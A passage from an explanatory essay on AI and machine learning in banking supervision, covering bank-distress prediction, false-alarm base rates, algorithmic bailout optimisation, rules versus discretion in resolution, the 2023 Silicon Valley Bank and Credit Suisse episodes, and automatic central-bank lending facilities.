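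The scores used as the target were also opinions, so a model trained on them learns to predict what supervisors will think, including whatever they overlook. Suss and Treitel checked the three big UK failures and found that the scores had classed all of them as distressed, including Northern Rock, which suffered a run in 2007. Yet the regulator's own audit found that its supervisors had failed to identify and follow up key risks at Northern Rock, so a better forecast would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

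Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), in *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, used a third target. They studied 176 large banks in 27 countries from 2017 to 2023 and counted a bank as distressed when its capital or liquidity came close to the required level. For the CET1 ratio, "close" meant no more than half a percentage point above all requirements and supervisory guidance. This definition produced 166 distress events. A random forest again predicted best, both for banks left out of its training data and for later periods. Measures of profitability and solvency were the most important predictors, as in the United States.

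This definition gives supervisors an early signal, but the signal also depends on their own decisions. The example bank from the first section had a CET1 ratio of 10 percent and needed 9, so it was well clear of distress. If its supervisor raised the requirement to 9.6 percent, the bank would immediately count as "distressed", even if its loans were no worse. If one AI system set requirements and another looked for thin headroom, the second would treat any mistake by the first as evidence that the bank was weak.

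The British and European results favour machine learning over regression, while the American study shows that regression can also work well when there are thousands of failures and good accounts. Since the three studies define trouble differently, their results can't show which method is best. Despite its advantage, the random forest is harder to interpret. Suss and Treitel note that supervisors may want to know how a larger capital buffer would change a bank's chance of distress, which is much easier to work out with a linear model. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the variables behind it, to recover some of the explanation.

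None of these models uses text. A language model could add inspection reports, board minutes and auditors' letters to the accounts, and some of what supervisors know about a bank exists only in such documents. But testing such a system on past cases can give misleading results. A language model trained on text from 2025 will have been trained on reports of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023. If it predicts failure from the bank's 2022 accounts, it may be reproducing those reports rather than forecasting, and removing the bank's name may not prevent this. A clean test requires banks that fail after the model's training ends, and it would take years to collect enough of them.

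### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate model produces mostly false alarms when failure is rare. Suppose 10 of a country's 5,000 banks will fail in the coming year, and a model catches 90 percent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound banks. It would flag 9 failing banks and about 250 sound ones.

| | Will fail | Will survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 250 | 259 |
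| No alarm | 1 | 4,740 | 4,741 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4,990** | **5,000** |

Only 9 of the 259 alarms, or 3.5 percent, are right. The model classifies 95 percent of all banks correctly, but a model that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8 percent correctly. For half the alarms to be right while the model still catches 9 failures, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5 percent to about 0.18 percent.

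The invented figures are close to real ones. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of surviving banks, the regression of Correia and colleagues also flags 92 percent of modern US failures. About 0.34 percent of the banks in their data fail in a given year, or 17 in 5,000. Among 5,000 banks, the model would flag roughly 16 of the 17 failures and raise about 500 false alarms, so about 3 percent of its alarms would be right.

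Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but many remain. Correia and colleagues looked at modern banks that were in the worst 5 percent for both profitability and reliance on expensive funding. Of these, 27 percent failed within three years, compared with about 1 percent of all banks. An authority that closed every bank in this group would have closed nearly three that would have survived those three years for each one that would have failed.

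Whether a 3.5 percent chance of failure justifies action depends on the action. The table shows about 28 false alarms for every true one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if missing a failure does more than about 28 times the harm of a false alarm. Extra inspections easily meet this condition because they cost little, and the model has cut the list from 5,000 banks to 259 while missing only one of the ten that fail. Closures do not come close to meeting it, because closing a sound bank destroys a business and may frighten other banks' customers. The forecast can therefore be used without human supervision to choose which banks to inspect, but it is far too weak to be used that way to choose which to close.

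When Suss and Treitel gave missed cases more weight relative to false alarms, the random forest's lead over the other models grew. They could vary this weighting because it is a policy choice that the data do not determine.

Acting on the warnings also distorts the data used to train the next model. Suppose an alarm leads supervisors to make a bank raise capital, and the bank survives. The data now show an alarm followed by survival, which looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records would associate the danger signs with survival and might stop flagging them. To prevent this, an authority would have to record what its supervisors did after each warning, and even then it could only estimate what would have happened had they not acted.

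### Why crises of the whole system are harder to predict

Rescue decisions are hardest when many banks are in trouble at once, and there is little data on such crises. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, according to the crisis database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. A country that used only its own data since 1940 would have about two crises to learn from.

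To get more examples of crises, researchers pool countries and use older data. Macro Hive's *Can machine learning help predict crises* describes a Bank of England staff paper with 2,499 yearly observations from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. At one crisis per country every 43 years, that would amount to about 58 crises, compared with more than 5,000 failed banks in the American data. These crises are not all independent, because the 2008 crisis struck many countries together. Using data from the 1890s also assumes that banking still works in a similar way.

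With so few cases, researchers disagree about whether machine learning helps at all. Central Banking's *Machine learning model flags importance of yield curve for crisis prediction* reports that the Bank of England paper's machine-learning model "generally outperforms" logistic regression. The model's leading predictors were credit growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. But *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) found that simple regression matched or beat the newer methods. A handful of crises can determine which method performs better, so neither result should carry much weight alone.

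For comparison, Correia and colleagues put the usual AUC for predicting financial crises from credit and asset prices at 0.65 to 0.75, measured on the same data used to fit the models. A model with an AUC of 0.70 might catch 70 percent of crises while flagging 30 percent of calm years. Over 43 years with one crisis, it would raise about 13 false alarms and have a 30 percent chance of missing the crisis. A government that prepared for a crisis every third year would soon start ignoring the warnings.

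Danielsson and Uthemann see a more basic problem than the number of cases. They argue that every crisis grows from the same broad weaknesses (heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and mistrust among firms that cannot see each other's positions), but the details are new each time. In 2008, the crucial channel was subprime mortgages packaged into complex securities, and officials learned only afterwards which data would have revealed it. The authorities also usually act when they see a danger coming, so the crises that do happen tend to be the ones nobody expected.

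Systemic crises are rare, but each includes many individual bank failures, so training a model on those failures can partly make up for the shortage of crises. Correia and colleagues added up their predictions for individual American banks and compared the total with the actual failure rate in the following year. Since 1970, the predictions account for 81 percent of the variation in that rate, even though the model was not trained on systemic crises as such.

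The method works less well as a warning than the number suggests. It seems good at identifying which banks will fail in a crisis, but less good at predicting the crisis itself. After the 2008 crisis, US bank failures peaked in 2010, so a forecast made at the end of 2009 could draw on accounts that already showed heavy losses. By then, the government had made its biggest rescue decisions. The method also predicted too few failures during the Great Depression, when failing banks may have caused others to fail.

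Newer AI weakens another part of the argument, because scarce data are less of an obstacle to forming a view than they were in 2024. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in June 2024 that data-driven systems confidently give advice on questions for which they have little relevant training data. This is truer of a model fitted to a table of crises than of the language models of 2026, which were trained on histories, official inquiries and economic theory and can reason about a new kind of security even if it has not yet caused a crisis.

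Because systemic crises are rare, an AI system's advice on them is also hard to check. A supervisor can test a bank-failure model against hundreds of later outcomes, but a system that advises on systemic crises may not be tested in a real one in a given country for decades, and by then its developers will have replaced it many times. Even if the system becomes very capable, the authority will have little direct evidence of how reliable it is in a systemic crisis, when reliability matters most.

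### From forecasting a failure to choosing a response

Even when an early-warning model correctly predicts that a bank is about to fail, it is little help in deciding what to do next, because it learns which figures accompany failure, and these need not be the causes. Banks that rely on expensive funding fail more often, perhaps because the funding weakens them or perhaps because cheaper lenders have already noticed something wrong. Correia and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right, since forecasting doesn't require one. An authority considering putting money into the bank has to know, because it must estimate what the money would change.

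The algorithm also has to determine whether the bank is insolvent or merely short of cash. A solvent bank facing a run can survive on an emergency loan, but an insolvent one needs someone to absorb its losses. Correia and colleagues estimated that a run could have brought down a solvent bank in less than 8 percent of US failures before deposit insurance if failure itself destroys none of a bank's value, and in 22 percent if it destroys 20 percent of that value. An algorithm that assumed every failing bank was insolvent would therefore have been right most of the time, but its error rate depends on how much value failure destroys, which nobody can observe directly.

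An example with invented numbers shows how such estimates affect the choice. Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing, and its failure would cost society 100, of which taxpayers would bear a fraction s. The government can lower that chance to 5 percent by investing 10 in the bank's shares. It loses the 10 if the bank fails anyway, and otherwise sells the shares at the price it paid.

Without the investment, taxpayers expect to lose 20 percent of 100s, or 20s. With it, they expect to lose 5 percent of (100s + 10), or 5s + 0.5. Rescue is cheaper for them when 5s + 0.5 is less than 20s, which means s is above 0.5/15, or about 3.3 percent.

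| Taxpayers' share of the cost | Expected loss without rescue | Expected loss with rescue | Cheaper for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.55 | No rescue |
| 3.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | No difference |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.00 | Rescue |
| 50% | 10.00 | 3.00 | Rescue |

The answer depends heavily on how much the rescue lowers the chance of failure. If the investment lowers it only to 15 percent, taxpayers expect to lose 15s + 1.5, and rescue pays only when their share exceeds 30 percent, rather than 3.3 percent. The effect of a rescue is also one of the hardest numbers to estimate, because no one observes the same bank both with and without a rescue.

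### An algorithm that chooses rescues

Petrone, Rodosthenous and Latora applied this kind of reasoning to a whole network of banks in *An AI approach for managing financial systemic risk via bank bailouts* (*Nature Communications*, 2022). Of the work discussed here, theirs comes closest to an algorithm that makes the rescue decision.

Each bank in the network has total assets, equity and a probability of default in each period. Links between banks show how much one would lose if another defaulted. When a bank defaults, the banks that lent to it lose equity, and a standard formula, the Merton model, converts that loss into a higher probability of default. A bank that loses more than its equity defaults in the next period, so one default can lead to several.

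**States and actions.** A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, including every bank's balance sheet, which banks have failed, how much the government has invested in each, and how much time remains until the crisis ends. In each of seven periods, the government can buy new shares in banks or do nothing. The new capital makes a bank safer but increases the government's loss if the bank fails.

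When a bank defaults, taxpayers lose a fixed fraction α of its total assets, plus everything the government has invested in it. The algorithm looks for the series of government investments that minimises taxpayers' expected losses over the whole crisis, with later losses weighted slightly less than earlier ones.

There are too many possible futures for a computer to work out the best action by listing them all. With 35 banks, there are about 34 billion combinations of survivors and failures, without counting differences in their balance sheets.

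Petrone and colleagues therefore had the algorithm learn an approximation. It starts at the end of the crisis, where no further losses are possible. One period earlier, it can calculate the best action exactly, because only immediate losses matter. It then moves back another period, samples possible states, simulates the results of each action, and fits a formula that estimates the expected loss from any state. When it steps back again, it uses that formula to estimate later losses. It fits the formula with a form of regression, which makes it a much more transparent kind of AI than a large neural network.

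In a first test on ten invented banks, it could tell a well-connected bank from an isolated one. Investing a given amount in the best-connected bank always led to smaller losses than investing the same amount in the most isolated one.

Petrone and colleagues then used data on 35 large European banks from the end of 2014. The data gave each bank's total exposure to other financial institutions but not who owed what to whom, so they reconstructed a plausible network. The government could invest in every bank whose default probability exceeded 0.9 percent, up to 3 percent of that bank's assets. At the start, only Spain's BFA and Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena exceeded that threshold.

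The best policy was to invest nothing in a rescue when α was below about 0.079 percent of a bank's assets, and to invest the full 3 percent when it was above that. The smallest investment, half a percent, was usually the worst option, since it put public money at risk without making the banks much safer. When Petrone and colleagues halved every bank's capital, the threshold fell to about 0.05 percent and the best investment above it fell to 1.5 percent.

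A rough calculation with the study's inputs shows where the threshold comes from. Monte dei Paschi had assets of €201 billion and a default probability of 0.93 percent per period. In the model, €6 billion of new capital cuts this probability to 0.021 percent, the lowest the model allows for any bank. Over a single period, ignoring contagion, the expected losses with and without a rescue are equal when α is about 0.07 percent, close to the published figure. At that level, the bank's failure would cost taxpayers only about €140 million. Investing €6 billion to prevent it makes sense only because the model treats the investment as almost perfectly safe.

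The minimum of 0.021 percent comes from the rating scale of one bank, Credit Suisse, where it is the highest default probability for the best rating. If a rescued bank were ten times as likely to fail as that, the same rough calculation would put the threshold near 0.9 percent. Petrone and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration and say that a proper calibration would require a central bank's resources and confidential data. The general pattern, that rescue is worthwhile only above some stake, is more reliable than any particular figure.

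They also found that a first rescue makes a second more attractive. In the network of ten banks, once the government had put even a little into the most isolated bank, its best move was to put in much more. The same happens in the toy calculation. If the government already has 10 in the bank, doing nothing means an expected loss of 20s + 2, while investing another 10 reduces it to 5s + 1. The second investment lowers the expected loss even if taxpayers bear none of the cost of failure, because it protects the first. Bank managers can work this out, and Petrone and colleagues warn that a bank rescued once may take more risk.

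### What the objective leaves out

The discussion of the results includes that warning, but the algorithm's calculations do not account for it. The default probabilities change with losses and new capital but not with a bank's expectation of rescue, so the algorithm assumes that rescues do not affect how banks behave. Banks' responses to a known rescue rule are a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

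The objective also includes only taxpayers' losses. In the toy example, at a share of 1 percent, rescue costs taxpayers an extra 0.35 on average and spares everyone else an expected loss of 14.85. An algorithm that minimises taxpayers' losses would still let the bank fail. That may be defensible where the losses fall on shareholders and bondholders, who were paid to take the risk, but they also fall on small firms that lose their credit and workers who lose their jobs. To treat these groups differently, the objective would need a separate weight for each.

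The algorithm also has no option for an orderly wind-down. It can only buy shares or wait, and a bank that fails drops out of the network. A real authority could put the bank into resolution instead, and a successful sale or bail-in may be better than either of the algorithm's choices. A recommendation to rescue therefore shows only that rescue is better than letting the bank collapse.

The algorithm also lacks legal limits. It can immediately invest in any bank above the risk threshold, without the approvals that a real rescue needs. Programmers could add some of these limits by removing forbidden actions from the algorithm's list of options. Others are harder to add because they depend on judgements, such as whether a resolution is in the public interest.

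The study also assumes that the European Union, then including the UK, has one government answerable to all European taxpayers, although finance ministers answer to national taxpayers. If half the damage from a bank's failure would fall abroad, a national government using the same algorithm would leave that half out and might refuse a rescue that was worthwhile for Europe as a whole. Two neighbouring governments could both run the calculation correctly and still each wait for the other to pay for the rescue.

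Most importantly, someone has to set α, the number that determines the choice between rescue and wind-down, because the algorithm does not estimate it. The value is the same for every bank, and real cases show how difficult it would be to set. Petrone and colleagues note that the UK government bought £45.5 billion of shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and 2009, at an estimated eventual cost to taxpayers of about £27 billion. The UK's public spending watchdog judged the government's support for banks justified, but found the cost of letting a major bank collapse hard to imagine. The estimated loss on the Royal Bank of Scotland shares also casts doubt on the assumption that a government can sell its shares for roughly what it paid.

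### Whether anyone can fix the objective in advance

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that improving the algorithm to include more groups, options and countries would be enough. They think the aims of crisis management can be set beforehand only in very general terms, such as preventing the failure of systemically important banks. The actions needed to meet such an aim depend on facts and interests that become visible only during the crisis, and on the politics of the day. Earlier rescues may be poor guides because they served the aims of their own time. An AI system would then lack both a stated objective and good examples from which to infer one.

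One reply is that human officials face the same problem. Neither European Union law nor the UK's code ranks the objectives of resolution, so officials who choose between a sale and a bail-in over a weekend also have no agreed weights. Exhaustion, or the last opinion they heard, may influence their choice. Danielsson and Uthemann accept part of this, writing that both humans and AI make more mistakes when objectives change and events are rare.

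The reply is strongest for ordinary failures, where the objective can be fixed in advance. Congress has already set the FDIC's least-cost rule, which applies to most American bank failures, and a computer could follow it. The difficulty is concentrated in the rare cases that may qualify for the systemic-risk exception, because only then do officials have to decide whether least cost is the wrong aim.

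In those cases, officials differ from an algorithm like that of Petrone and colleagues mainly in being able to work out their aims while they decide. The algorithm needs a value for α before it can calculate anything. Ministers can start without a settled view, learn that a particular bank handles most of a region's payroll, and decide that this matters more than they had thought. They also have the authority to make that decision for the public. A programmer who chose α the year before would have made the decision without that authority, and perhaps without realising they were making it.

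As of 2026, AI no longer needs a precise objective, because language models can work without explicit weights. An official could give one the text of the law, the bank's accounts and the bids received, and ask it for a recommendation with supporting arguments. But any recommendation that favours one aim over another implies some weighting, and here nobody would have chosen it. The weighting might also change when the developer updates the model or when the official words the question differently.

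An authority could at least reveal that weighting before a crisis by presenting the system with hundreds of invented failures, changing one detail at a time, and noting where the recommendation switches from wind-down to rescue. If the system recommends rescue once taxpayers' expected losses fall below a certain amount per job saved, officials can consider whether they agree with that amount. Officials could also judge the same cases themselves, which might reveal weightings they did not expect.

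Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that in times of stress, people should specify the objectives and AI should react to events in pursuit of them. For a failing bank, the AI could run the same calculation under several objectives. If the taxpayers' share of the cost is 10 percent, rescue is the better choice in the toy example whether the aim is to protect taxpayers or society as a whole, and officials can turn to checking the estimates. If the share is 1 percent, the two aims give opposite answers that better estimates of the same numbers won't reconcile, so a minister would have to choose between the aims, probably before the markets open on Monday.

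## Fixed rules against human discretion when a bank is failing

The strongest case for taking the decision away from people starts with the fact that a minister who can decide the government's aims over a weekend can also drop the aims it announced the year before. Even if the minister chooses well on the day, the public may still be worse off because the banks knew beforehand what the choice would be.

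### The promise not to rescue

Suppose the failure of a large bank would cost the economy 100, while a rescue would cost 30. If the bank's managers expect a rescue, they take large risks, and the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing each year. If they expect no rescue, they are more careful, and the chance is 1 percent. A government that always rescues the bank loses 3 a year on average, and one that never does loses 1, so the government should promise never to rescue it.

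If the bank fails anyway, keeping the promise costs 100 and breaking it costs 30, so the government breaks it. The managers can work this out in advance, so they never believe the promise, and the country pays 3 a year instead of 1. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the government has to act on it. A government might keep its promise to convince other banks that it means what it says, but it would bear the damage now, and most of the benefit would go to later governments.

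An AI that is better at finding the best action in the circumstances does not solve this problem and, if anything, makes the promise harder to keep. The algorithm of Petrone and colleagues calculates the cheapest course from whatever point the crisis has reached, so it would rescue the bank for the same reason as the minister, and managers could count on that. A commitment needs a rule that ignores the 70 to be saved on the day. An ordinary statute can contain such a rule, provided the legislature doesn't repeal it during the crisis.

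### Why officials wait

Officials also put off dealing with weak banks, which economists call forbearance. Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail*, followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in the sample, and governments acted more slowly when a country's other banks were also weak. As the health of those other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate of intervention rose by about 15 to 40 percent. The banks that governments took over or closed lost an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year, so many had probably been losing money for years.

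Waiting may be sensible when many banks are weak, since closing them all at once could bring down the rest. But the tendency to wait was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that officials were also short of the money to intervene.

Prudence does not explain delays that follow the electoral calendar well. In an earlier paper using the same data, Brown and Dinç (2005) found that governments were more likely to take over or close a failing bank shortly after an election than shortly before one. Liu and Ngo (2014) found a similar pattern in the United States, where bank failure was about 45 percent less likely in the year before an election for state governor. The drop was twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature. These elections are held on fixed dates, so the health of the banks cannot explain the pattern.

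A rule that set the date of intervention would remove this effect, but it would also prevent waiting when waiting is sensible. In a recession, it might close a dozen banks in the same month.

### What a bail-in reveals

*Rules versus discretion in bank resolution* (Walther and White, 2020) argues that even an honest official with no election to worry about may act too weakly, because officials know things about a bank that its creditors do not, and creditors watch what officials do. The argument is easiest to follow in an early draft of the paper (Walther and White, 2015). The numbers below are invented to fit it.

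| | If the assets are good | If the assets are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the assets, if held | 100 | 70 |
| Short-term debt | 60 | 60 |
| Long-term bonds | 30 | 30 |
| Equity | 10 | −20 |
| Proceeds of a hurried sale (80% of value) | 80 | 56 |
| Bail-in that would bring equity to 10 | 0 | 30 |

The supervisor knows whether the assets are good or bad, but the short-term creditors have only public news, such as the share price and the published accounts. If poor news leads them to put the chance of bad assets at 80 percent, they expect the assets to be worth 76 and a hurried sale to raise 60.8. That covers the 60 they are owed, so they have no reason to run.

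Now suppose the assets are bad and the bank needs the supervisor to bail in 30 of bonds. If supervisors do this only when assets are bad, creditors can infer from a bail-in that a hurried sale would raise just 56. Anyone who waits while the others withdraw will get nothing, so a run may start. The supervisor fears a run more than an undercapitalised bank, so it does not bail in the bonds. The bank keeps operating with debts that exceed its assets by 20.

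A fixed rule can solve this problem. If the law requires a bail-in of 30 whenever public news is this poor, creditors learn nothing from it about what the supervisor knows, so they still expect 60.8 from a sale and stay. The drawback is that in one case out of five the assets are good and the bondholders give up 30 needlessly. After good public news, when the chance of bad assets might be only 10 percent, the same rule would be wrong nine times out of ten. Walther and White therefore recommend binding rules when public news falls below a threshold, and discretion above it. They generally favour a lower threshold and milder bail-ins when public news is an unreliable guide to a bank's health.

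In the later version, *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution* (White and Walther, 2019), supervisors with good news are tempted to be lenient. A supervisor who sees that the assets are worth 100 wants to spare the bondholders, and doing so reassures the creditors. But once supervisors spare the good banks, a bail-in reveals that a bank is bad, and its creditors run. Leniency is reasonable in each case but destroys the protection against runs when supervisors practice it generally. The rule therefore has to bind even when the supervisor knows that a particular bank doesn't need a bail-in. White and Walther acknowledge that enforcing it could mean punishing an official for failing to write down debt at such a bank.

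An AI system with access to inspection reports would have the same problem as the supervisor, because creditors could infer the contents of the reports from its decisions. To prevent that, its designers would have to withhold the confidential data in bad times, which would remove much of its advantage in accuracy over a formula.

In the model, if the government can still put public money into a bank, creditors worry less about runs, and supervisors can tailor each bail-in to the bank. Forbidding rescues makes the signalling problem worse and calls for tighter rules on bail-ins. Current law fits this poorly, because since 2008 governments have made rescues harder while leaving bail-ins largely to officials' judgement.

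### Two automatic rules

The United States has had a partly automatic rule since 1991. Prompt corrective action, in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, sorts banks by several capital ratios and attaches consequences to each category. The table below simplifies the three lowest categories, using only the CET1 ratio for the first two:

| Category | Measure | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
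| Undercapitalised | CET1 ratio below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | CET1 ratio below 3% | The supervisor must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of new shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The supervisor must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, with exceptions |

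The last threshold is above zero so that the authorities can close a bank while it still has something left for its creditors. The example bank from the first section, with equity of €6 billion and assets of €100 billion, would reach that threshold after losing about €4.1 billion, with €1.9 billion of equity left.

The exceptions give officials back some discretion. The supervisor can act differently if the FDIC agrees that doing so would better serve the law's purpose, and the two can renew that finding every 90 days. If the bank is still critically short of capital about nine months later, they can keep it open only if it meets several conditions, including that the heads of both agencies certify it as viable.

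Contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, put the rule in a contract. When a bank's CET1 ratio falls below a set level, the bonds turn into shares or lose their value. After its first loss of €2 billion, the example bank had equity of €4 billion and a CET1 ratio of 6.9 percent. If €1.5 billion of its bonds had been CoCos with a 7 percent trigger, they would have converted at once. Equity would have risen to €5.5 billion and the ratio to 9.5 percent, above the required 9 percent, without an official having to reveal anything. White and Walther show that such bonds can serve the same purpose as a legal rule, as long as the supervisor can't control the trigger.

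That condition is hard to meet with an accounting ratio. Supervisors influence when a bank has to recognise a bad loan, so they can delay the trigger by delaying recognition of the loss. A trigger based on the share price avoids this problem but can be self-fulfilling. If investors expect conversion to dilute their shares, they sell, and the further fall in price can trigger the conversion.

### March 2023

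On 8 March 2023, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise $2 billion of capital. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March, almost a quarter of the bank's deposits and nearly three times its capital. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank, bringing the two-day total to about 85 percent of deposits.

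Prompt corrective action would not have closed Silicon Valley Bank. The bank reported equity of $15.5 billion at the end of 2022, and the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* puts its assets at about $209 billion. Its simple equity-to-assets ratio was therefore 7.4 percent, far above the 2 percent threshold. Even if the bank had crossed the threshold on the morning of the run, the 90-day deadline would have been too long to help.

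The ratio was misleading because accounting rules let a bank record bonds it intends to hold to maturity at roughly what it paid for them, even if their market price has fallen. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about 24 percent of its market value if investors come to demand 4.5 percent. If the example bank held €20 billion of such bonds, it would have lost €4.7 billion of its €6 billion in equity at market prices, and the remaining equity would equal 1.3 percent of its assets. Its reported CET1 ratio would still be 10 percent.

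Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that anyone could see from Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory filings that it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from June 2022 that listed the bank's parent among those with the highest unrealised losses relative to CET1 capital. Yet supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, and the Federal Reserve's review of the failure (2023) concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. The episode is evidence against both fixed rules and human discretion, because the rule relied on a capital measure that did not count these losses, and supervisors who knew about them were slow to act.

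A trigger based on market values would probably have caught Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, but it would first have caught the smaller banks that ranked above it on the Fed's list. Unrealised losses are most dangerous when depositors are likely to leave, and more than 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. A good trigger would have needed to measure both unrealised losses and uninsured deposits, and someone would have had to choose how to combine them before interest rates rose.

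Holders of Credit Suisse's CoCos lost their money through the kind of human decision that such bonds are supposed to make unnecessary. Customers had been withdrawing money for months when, on 19 March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's takeover by UBS with state support. The bank's capital had not fallen to the level at which its CoCos would automatically lose their value, but the Swiss supervisor ordered the write-off anyway, citing the state's support. Bondholders have challenged the order in court. Almost all CoCos have a clause that lets the supervisor act before the automatic trigger.

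### What banks do with a rule they know

Goodhart's law, which explains what German banks did with their default estimates, also applies to triggers. If the example bank recognises all €2 billion of its loss, its CET1 ratio is 6.9 percent and its CoCos convert. If it recognises only €1.9 billion this quarter, the ratio is just under 7.1 percent and they don't convert. The bank could also recognise the full loss and sell €1 billion of business loans, which would lift the ratio just above 7 percent. Neither choice gives the bank more capital. If many banks do this, they will cluster just above the threshold, and a ratio of 7.1 percent will no longer show whether a bank is healthy or hiding a loss.

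Shareholders' incentives depend on the contract. If the bonds convert into shares, existing shareholders are diluted, so they want to avoid conversion. If the bonds are written off instead, shareholders gain €1.5 billion when the ratio falls below the trigger, and they may prefer to recognise losses early.

An authority could keep its rule secret, or leave the decision to a learning system that has no stated threshold. Central bankers have long done something similar by refusing to say whether they would rescue a bank, a practice called constructive ambiguity. Suppose a gamble is worth 4 to a bank's owners if the state would rescue the bank and loses them 8 if it would not. If the probability of rescue is p, the gamble is worth 4p − 8(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. An authority that rescued half of all failing banks would therefore deter this gamble just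 as well as one that never rescued any.

Ambiguity works only while banks can't estimate the probability of a rescue. The managers of a very large bank may put it close to 1, for the same reasons that a promise not to rescue the bank is hard to believe. White and Walther find that some randomness in bail-ins could help in their model, but that officials could not carry it out as promised because nobody can check what they privately know. A program could run the lottery as promised, with auditors to verify the draw, but the government would then have to tell one bank's creditors that they had lost their money in a draw.

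Banks' AI could erode ambiguity further. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect a bank's AI to consider the central bank's likely response when it decides whether to run. Rescues are rare, but a language model could look for clues to that response in laws, speeches and the official histories of past crises. Routine supervisory decisions are far more common. If a learning system made them, a bank could compare thousands of its own reports with the system's responses and estimate the hidden thresholds.

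The same authors propose direct links through which an authority's AI could query banks' AI engines on how they would react to a shock or a new policy. This could reveal that twenty banks plan to sell the same bonds. The queries would also give the banks a record of which shocks the authority worries about and which responses it is considering. A bank that knew how the authority used the answers could adjust its answers accordingly.

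### Crises that last hours

When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or run, selling risky assets and hoarding cash. The first to run gets the best prices, and the last may fail. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will shorten this process from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because it can take in the news and act on it quickly. If the banks' AI systems all decide to stay, the banks absorb the shock and the market looks calmer than before. If they all decide to run, the crash is faster and deeper. An authority that judged stability by everyday price movements might therefore think AI had made the system safer.

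Existing defences were designed for a slower pace. The liquidity coverage ratio, a Basel rule, requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in a stress scenario. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the rule's assumptions about withdrawals will hold once AI manages banks' cash, which they report is already happening at some banks. In their article for the Systemic Risk Centre, they add that decisions requiring committee meetings will probably come too late.

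The forecast of minutes or hours rests on reasoning about incentives, and no banking crisis has yet tested it. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was fast even with human customers making the decisions, so still faster runs are plausible. Authorities can gain time by closing banks temporarily, as they did in Cyprus in 2013 while they completed the bail-ins. But creditors who expect such a closure have a reason to withdraw their money sooner.

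### Lending that starts by itself

Danielsson and Uthemann propose liquidity facilities that open without human intervention when chosen market indicators reach a threshold. Banks, and perhaps other firms that matter to important markets, could then borrow cash or securities from the central bank. The terms would be fixed beforehand, including which assets the central bank accepts as collateral and the discount it applies to their market value. With a 10 percent discount, bonds worth 100 would secure a loan of 90.

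An automatic lending facility might prevent a run by being predictable. Suppose staying in the market earns a bank 1 if the central bank lends in time and costs it 10 if the loan comes too late, while running costs 2 either way. Staying is better only if the bank thinks the chance of timely help is above 8 in 11, or about 73 percent. If it expects a committee to argue for hours and puts the chance at 60 percent, it runs, but if the loan is automatic and it puts the chance at 95 percent, it stays and may never need the money. This is why Danielsson and Uthemann think requiring human approval could make a crisis more likely.

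The facility would also fit well with Walther and White's argument. In the example with 60 of short-term debt, creditors run when they learn the truth because a hurried sale would raise only 56. If they knew the central bank would lend the missing 4, the supervisor could bail in the bonds openly.

In a more ambitious version, the central bank's own AI would test possible interventions on the banks' engines and carry out the best one, by itself or with a human on the loop. This might handle an unfamiliar shock better than a fixed threshold. But it loses some of the predictability that makes the simpler facility work, because a bank cannot be sure what the AI will choose.

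Both versions rely on a market indicator, which can't show whether a bank is insolvent or solvent but short of cash. If Kupiec is right about Silicon Valley Bank, its assets at market prices were worth less than its debts, and no loan secured at those prices could have covered every depositor. A large automatic loan would have paid the customers who left first in full, and the loss would have fallen on those who stayed and on the deposit insurer. Lending against the bonds' face value would have covered more withdrawals, but the central bank would have taken on part of the loss. A known facility also gives banks a reason to hold less cash, so its price must be high enough that they would rather not use it.

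These problems are manageable because a loan can be short. The central bank can lend overnight against good collateral, and officials can refuse to renew the loan the next day. If the indicator was wrong, the borrower repays the loan with interest. A bank closure can't be undone, because customers move their accounts, staff leave and other firms take over the business. A court that later finds the closure mistaken can only award compensation. In the previous section's example, more than 95 of every 100 alarms are false. Automatic lending would then make more than 95 unnecessary loans for every 100 alarms, most of them repaid within days, while automatic closure would destroy the same number of sound banks.

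Converting CoCos falls between the two. A false alarm moves money from one group of investors to another, but the bank stays open and a later payment can correct the transfer. A fixed trigger is therefore easier to defend for these bonds than for closing a bank, especially since investors agreed to the trigger when they bought the bonds.

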